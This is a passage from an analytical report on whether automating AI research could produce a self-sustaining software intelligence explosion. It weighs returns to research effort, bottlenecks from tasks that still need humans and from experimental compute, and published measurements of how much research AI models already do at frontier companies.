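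Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the most recent. It uses the efficiency of running models instead of training them, which fits the software loop better because the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which puts r almost exactly at the threshold. However, Tadepalli simply divides one growth rate by the other, the method that gave badly wrong results for chess. The efficiency figure is also uncertain. It pools four estimates, three of which concern training, and Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

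### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly such returns would speed up progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore r = 1.39. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
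2. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
3. Software has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so they use this for the first doubling.
4. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

About a year and a half after full automation, AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year today. This estimate is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any immediate jump from the current pace when AI takes over the research.

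In another respect the calculation is optimistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 before their allowance for compute. If λ is 0.6 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months instead of 17. It also requires software efficiency to double about 20 times, a gain of about a million times, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation.

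The data can't determine λ precisely. Erdil and colleagues' 90 percent range for computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.02. A forecast of 17 months therefore depends heavily on a parameter that researchers have barely measured, as well as on r, which is also uncertain.

### Counting research effort

These estimates all need a measure of research effort, and the obvious measures miss a lot. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique that helps researchers train very deep neural networks. Language models use it, but it owes much to work on computer vision, so a count of papers about language leaves out some of the research that improved language models. Counting all computer vision papers too would be no better, because most have nothing to do with language models.

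Staff counts have the same problem, because companies such as OpenAI borrow ideas from universities. They also tend to exaggerate growth, since a young company can double its staff far more easily than a whole field. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Differences in talent could also raise the estimate, because if new recruits are less productive than existing staff, doubling the staff less than doubles the effort.

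Other errors would make r too high. Compute grew at the same time as the workforce, so some gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may have depended on more chips. Ho and Whitfill's rough correction for fixed compute brings all their estimates below 1. Progress is also measured as an average rate over several years, which hides any change during that period. Ho and Whitfill suspect that progress sped up when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

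### Extrapolating to an explosion

Even a precise estimate of r from past data might not apply to an explosion. Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, the AI workforce could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years, and no field has gone through anything similar.

The equation fails most clearly when the workforce is extremely large. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make infinite progress on software almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version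 of the equation in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are even harder to estimate.

r will also change over time, falling to zero by the time software reaches its physical limits and research can no longer improve it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r drops by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency. Starting from 1.2, it would fall below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings between the first fully automated researchers and those limits, and progress would slow from then on. They stress that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limits, or they might collapse much earlier because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments.

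## How much do tasks that still need humans slow the loop?

People still do part of the work of AI research. As long as they do, the AI workforce can grow enormously while research speeds up much less, because the rest of the work has to wait for the human part.

### Why a few tasks can set the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code, running experiments and analysing data take 90 of them, and people spend the other ten choosing what to try and checking the results. If AI makes the 90 days of work instant, the project still takes ten days, so research goes ten times as fast. Making the AI a thousand times cheaper to run would not speed up the project any further, but halving the human part to five days would double the pace. If AI speeds up the 90 days of work only tenfold, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about five times as fast as before.

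Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because AI now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become a bottleneck.

Real research is more flexible than this example. If good judgement is scarce but experiments are easy to set up, a team can try ten mediocre ideas instead of thinking hard about one. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions and the example holds exactly. If σ is between 0 and 1, plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another, but the shortage still caps progress. There is no cap if σ is 1 or more.

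The table shows the upper limit on total research, as a multiple of what people could do without AI, if AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people concentrate on the rest.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

The value 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers, so it is hard to know whether automating 90 percent of research would have a dramatic effect or only a useful one.

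### Two conditions for an explosion

The formula behind these ceilings comes from Tadepalli, whose model drops the assumption of full automation. AI can do some research tasks, only people can do the others, and the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Better AI helps in two ways:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

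In the model, capability is separate from efficiency, so even unlimited copies of an AI can't do a task beyond its ability. For tasks the AI can do, one excellent result still counts as equivalent to many adequate ones, so an AI that writes better code at the same cost is considered more efficient rather than more capable.

Research output stays limited if AI only learns to do more tasks or only becomes more efficient. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 9,000. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and total research can't exceed the equivalent of 10,000 people. If AI becomes more efficient but can still do only half the tasks, the limit is about 5,900 people when σ is 0.61, however many AI workers there are.

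The model keeps the Jones equation, dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β), but A now stands for the general level of AI technology. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ). Whether progress accelerates then follows in four steps:

1. Total research R cannot exceed the combined supply of human and AI workers. With chips fixed, this supply eventually grows in proportion to A^η.
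2. R also cannot exceed the ceiling set by human-only tasks, which is the number of researchers multiplied by A^(μ/(1−σ)).
3. In the long run, R grows at the rate of whichever limit grows more slowly.
4. Putting each limit into the Jones equation and dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη−β) or A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β).

Progress keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive, which means that two ratios must both be above 1:

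efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency ratio is the same r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability ratio is how many times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. In this model, people always do some of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough.

### Estimating the two ratios

Tadepalli had no direct data on the share of research tasks that AI can do, and estimated how fast it is rising from METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. The calculation uses continuous growth rates, so a rate of 0.69 a year means doubling annually:

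1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which the model rules out by holding compute fixed.
3. In METR's set of tasks, long ones are rare enough that each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60 percent of the work still left to people.
4. Together these figures imply that software progress shrinks the human-only share at a rate of about 1.16 a year, or by roughly two thirds.
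5. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86 a year. Dividing 1.16 by 0.86, and then by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives capability returns of about 3.45.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with uncertain inputs drawn at random from ranges based on published estimates. Slow efficiency progress was the only obstacle in 37 percent of the simulations, and slow capability progress was the only obstacle in 7 percent. Both were too slow in another 7 percent.

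Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the chance of an explosion. The ranges are meant to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different percentage. For instance, the simulations treat every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely because nobody knows which values are more likely. The model also leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even if both conditions held.

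Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a firmer result. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. If this is right, tasks that need humans are a smaller obstacle than slow growth in the number of AI workers that a fixed stock of chips can run.

But the capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The 60 percent in step 3 depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers capability returns to about 1.4, as does setting σ to 0 instead of 0.61. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, and the tasks that still need humans would then stop the loop.

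The method also assumes that length alone determines how hard a task is for AI, with longer tasks being harder. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Deciding which experiment should get next month's chips might take a senior researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a ten-hour debugging job. If so, AI could master very long tasks without taking over the decisions that all the other work has to wait for.

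### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has collected the kind of data that would test this, but has published only totals. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, Anthropic, September 2026) reports how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale proposed by Epoch AI.

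By August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. This meant that Claude completed most of each task while a person only supervised. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least "collaboration" between Claude and staff, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is striking, even though Claude models did the rating. Its effect on the pace of research is less clear. If that 26 percent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be much larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. The index gives more weight to tasks that take more staff time, so it may undercount work that AI has already taken over.

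Measures of output, by contrast, tend to overstate the gains from AI. In the June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

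Even an accurate figure for productivity would not settle how much faster AI progresses. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that making everyone work five times as fast would be enough. On Redwood's view, a real fourfold gain would have nearly doubled the pace of AI progress, a much larger effect than Anthropic's estimate implies.

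OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI ag
 running time for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for less time than the staff worked. Agent time and human time are not equivalent, because an agent can spend a whole day on something a person would have abandoned after an hour. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but the company's compute had grown too.

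In OpenAI's data, people had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a task list from Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

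Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Can AI choose what to try?

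AI does best when somebody else has set the goal and the result is easy to score. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52-fold gain partly reflects how inefficient the starting program was, so it doesn't mean Claude could speed up a real training run by that much.

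Agents have also done well on a more open problem in AI safety, getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

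Choosing the next step is closer to the judgement that researchers still supply. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64 percent of the time. This sample favoured the AI because it included only poor human choices. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the AI's suggestion won only about 20 percent of the time.

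In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a fairer contest, giving AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours.

The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

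The quality of the final results has shown no such acceleration. It has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models are therefore getting much quicker at reaching expert-level results but are improving more slowly at exceeding them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs for original ideas. It found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this isn't proof that people are still needed for invention. Forty chip-hours on a well-defined problem may just be a poor setting for invention.

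A more serious limitation is that *TasteVal* supplies the problem and, usually, a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. *TasteVal* also doesn't test the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which Anthropic identifies as a remaining human advantage.

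Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI never acquired good taste, because most advances are incremental and each person could direct far more work. Most advances do seem to be incremental, since large new ideas arrive years apart. But if directing the work keeps taking a fixed amount of human effort, Amdahl's law limits the gain to one large jump in speed, and progress would compound only if that effort kept shrinking.

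### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid listing the tasks by asking how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one unit, and whether the extra research is enough to produce the next improvement. Their unit is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

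The calculation multiplies three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

1. **The return to research** is r, which is about 1 here because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
2. **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. **The response of research to capability** is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. This is the unknown.

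Since 1 × 6.5 × the unknown must be above 1, each point has to increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. At that rate, tripling efficiency adds seven points, which triple research effort, and the extra effort is just enough to keep the loop going.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear boost at the start of this period and the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey at the end. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would increase research effort only 1.9-fold, and the loop would fade.

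They call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. Research also needs inputs other than labour, so total research effort would rise by less than productivity on the tasks people use AI for.

However, 9 percent is an average, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points increased productivity by only 30 percent in total, the last eight must have roughly tripled it to make the whole gain fourfold, which works out to about 15 percent per point. The survey is therefore compatible with a loop that has recently reached the threshold.

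The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If research effort still tripled, tenfold growth would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. As in Tadepalli's simulations, the answer depends heavily on how fast software efficiency is growing, which AI companies could measure and publish.

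### Growth spurts and low-hanging fruit

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that acceleration lasts. AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to $50.5 million, a 9 percent gain in efficiency, because the process that AI can't improve already accounts for $50 million of the cost.

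A spurt can also end because a process reaches its limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. Near the threshold for self-amplification, the effect builds so slowly that it may look like ordinary progress at first. Fast progress may just reflect more chips and researchers. Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress alone cannot show whether the loop sustains itself.

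Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

h · e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) · e^(−ax)

where x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but has no effect on the second. If agents can reach 40 apples out of 100, they soon pick all 40, and running them again achieves nothing. People who were picking 10 percent of the remaining apples each month continue at 10 percent a month. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress and not a permanently faster pace.

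The examples that Cunningham and Shetty collected up to April 2026 fit this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and the roughly 20 that worked made training 11 percent faster in total. Most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 rounds. Muon, a new training algorithm invented by people, cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 percent each.

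Agents have become more capable since then, which corresponds to getting taller in the apple-picking model. *TasteVal* includes a category for submissions that change the structure of a known method instead of just tuning or combining existing ones. These made up at most one in 30 submissions from any model released before GPT-5.6 Sol, and only later models produced them more often.

AI agents could keep improving without human help if the improvements found by each generation made the next capable enough to find even more. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition in terms of time horizons, where each doubling must lead to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether that happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current abilities. Cunningham and Shetty expect plenty in areas such as prompting, where agents can test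 ideas cheaply, and fewer in the initial training of large models, where testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long and expensive experiment.

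## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the loop?

AI systems that could do every research task would still need chips to test their ideas, because reasoning alone rarely shows whether a change to a training method will help. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Once they had cut out every wasteful experiment, adding more researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips, and each improvement would still take more tests than the last.

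### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, based on total spending of about $5 billion on this compute and roughly $500 million for the runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent paid for experiments, but also for basic research, unreleased models and generating synthetic data (training material written by AI). The $5 billion is approximate because it comes from investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter of the year.

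Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used disclosures from the companies' stock-market listings to estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that companies like these spend far more on experiments than on final runs even though they can copy what the leaders discover.

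A rough calculation shows how much computing power each researcher might get. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price in 2024, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would rent about 6 million chip-hours a day for a year. If 2,000 people shared them, each would have about 3,000 a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions of AI researchers. They divide the 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model uses to do a day's worth of human work, which gives about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. If 20 million AI researchers shared the same chip-hours, each would get one chip for about 18 minutes a day.

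A company could shift compute from running AI researchers to running experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will devote only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to running AI researchers, compared with 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent for synthetic data. So far, spending on AI labour is rising. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

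Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them worth buying at current prices, but not whether a much larger workforce could manage with the same number of experiments.

### The speed ceiling

That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and experimental compute. Economists usually represent it with the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

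- **F** is total research effort, which takes the place of R in the Jones equation.
- **K** is experimental compute.
- **L** is research labour, human or AI.
- **γ** (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.

If today's K and L both count as 1, then F is also 1. Suppose K stays at 1 while the AI workforce grows without limit:

1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative.
2. L^ρ therefore shrinks towards zero as L grows.
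3. What remains is F = (γK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals γ^(1/ρ) × K.
4. With K = 1 and equal weights (γ = 0.5), this comes to 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table shows how much faster research would go with equal weights, assuming that progress is proportional to research effort (λ = 1).

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
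| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI have used this model to argue that a software explosion would stall. They took σ = 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 5. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that estimates from across the economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

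The ceiling also depends on γ, and equal weights may favor the software-only account too much. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of OpenAI's research spending at about two thirds. If γ is two thirds, the ceiling of 32 falls to 7.6 and the ceiling of 4 to 2.25.

A ceiling on research effort still allows a burst of fast progress. Suppose an unlimited AI workforce arrives all at once when software efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, and λ and β are both 1. If the ceiling is 32 times the earlier effort, efficiency rises 32-fold in a little over six months instead of almost two years. By then ideas are so much harder to find that the growth rate is back to its old level, and it keeps falling. If the ceiling is 4 times the earlier effort, efficiency rises only fourfold before growth slows to its old rate, in about five months instead of nine. The first case comes close to an intelligence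 explosion, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself in either case.

Whitfill and Wu work out when the acceleration would sustain itself if AI could fully replace human researchers and compute stayed fixed:

- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves (β below 0). Human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.
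- If σ is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling but grows more slowly than the workforce, and (1 − γ) × r must be above 1.
- If σ is above 1, the condition is simply that r is above 1, as if compute didn't matter.

In the middle case, γ is two thirds, so Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute leaves only a third of r. Even their estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63. They also estimated r from OpenAI's compute and staff instead of from published papers. The continuous annual growth rates were about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Weighting compute by two thirds and staff by one third gives effort growth of about 1.15, so r is 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it.

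### One set of data, two answers

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering the years between 2014 and 2024 in which each was active. Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that can't replace staff with compute will keep the same amount of compute per employee (σ = 0). If σ is 1, the company will double that amount, and if σ is 2, it will quadruple it.

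Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster. This gives σ = 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, counting only experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these that a company can afford is

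E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

If experiments must be frontier-size, they can become more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. For example, if the price of computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a frontier-size experiment costs five times as much as before. A company that could easily use staff instead would run fewer experiments and hire more people. The companies in the data kept devoting more of their budgets to compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily make this switch. Assuming frontier-size experiments, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without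 extra experiments.

The table gives the main estimates and Whitfill and Wu's checks on them, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
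| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to separate cause from effect | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold. The ceiling would then be about 330 with equal weights, or about 30 if compute has a weight of two thirds. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty. Allowing for errors in the data roughly doubles them for both main estimates, and four companies is a very small sample for any statistical conclusion.

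A more basic problem with the frontier-size estimate is that companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices and training compute. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

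The ratio probably did change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the final training run shrank while the budget almost doubled, OpenAI could afford many more experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu's data end before this, but it shows that the ratio can change a lot in a single year.

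It is hard to choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and it changed the answer completely. This counts against the raw-compute version, though less than it would if the figures for research compute were real measurements.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck, but expects it to matter much less than the manufacturing figures imply. His main reason is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments.

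If efficiency A multiplies both inputs to the production function, the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, then F also grows in proportion to A. This is true for any value of σ, because neither input falls behind the other. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is again that r is above 1.

This reply could fail in two ways. First, experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers only need compute to run, and training may not become more efficient as quickly as running does. If it improved more slowly, experiments would become the bottleneck again. Second, experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs, which would cancel out the efficiency gain. A company could avoid this second problem for a while by keeping its best models the same size and testing ideas on models of a fixed ability, which would take less compute each year.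 This would give it a larger AI workforce, but not necessarily a smarter one.

Davidson also doubts that frontier-size experiments are essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so by his account the number of frontier-size experiments the world could run fell significantly over ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but it assumes that software progress has been steady, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that quite weak. Some past gains may also have depended on larger scale.

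Shrinking experiments by a fixed factor, even 1,000, lets researchers run more of them to begin with, but the number still doesn't grow. As Whitfill and Wu note, this leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. For the number to keep growing, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones.

The same applies to choosing experiments well. The ceiling is proportional to K, so researchers who need only half the compute to learn the same thing double the ceiling. The 2.3-fold advantage over the best human expert that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Claude Opus 5.5 would raise a ceiling of 4 to about 9. A ceiling that doubled every few months would hardly limit progress, but such gains would have to continue long after researchers had stopped making obvious mistakes.

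Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports what AI researchers said they would do with abundant AI labour and limited compute. They suggested catching subtle bugs before a run, stopping unpromising experiments early, and concentrating on improvements that need no large experiments, such as scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty. These guesses don't narrow down σ much, because with a thousand times the labour and equal weights on labour and compute, a twofold speed-up corresponds to σ = 0.5 and a twentyfold one to a σ above 0.9.

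Davidson's remaining replies concern the manufacturing figures themselves:

- Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. A software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median.
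- Over longer periods σ tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that use the plentiful input. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades.
- AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

The first two are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but they don't show that the true σ is higher. A clever workforce may design much better experiments and still have to wait for the results. The last two point to a higher σ, if approaches that need little compute can produce enough progress.

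Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values cap the speed-up at levels he finds hard to believe. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and is doubtful about anything below 30. On this view, compute would matter little at first and a great deal later, once AI labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table of speed-ups suggests that the effect of compute would be noticeable sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

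Even with plentiful chips, a huge AI workforce might be hard to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If AI labour grew extremely quickly, coordination could become the larger problem, and companies would need better ways to split a project among many agents.

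### Is today the right baseline?

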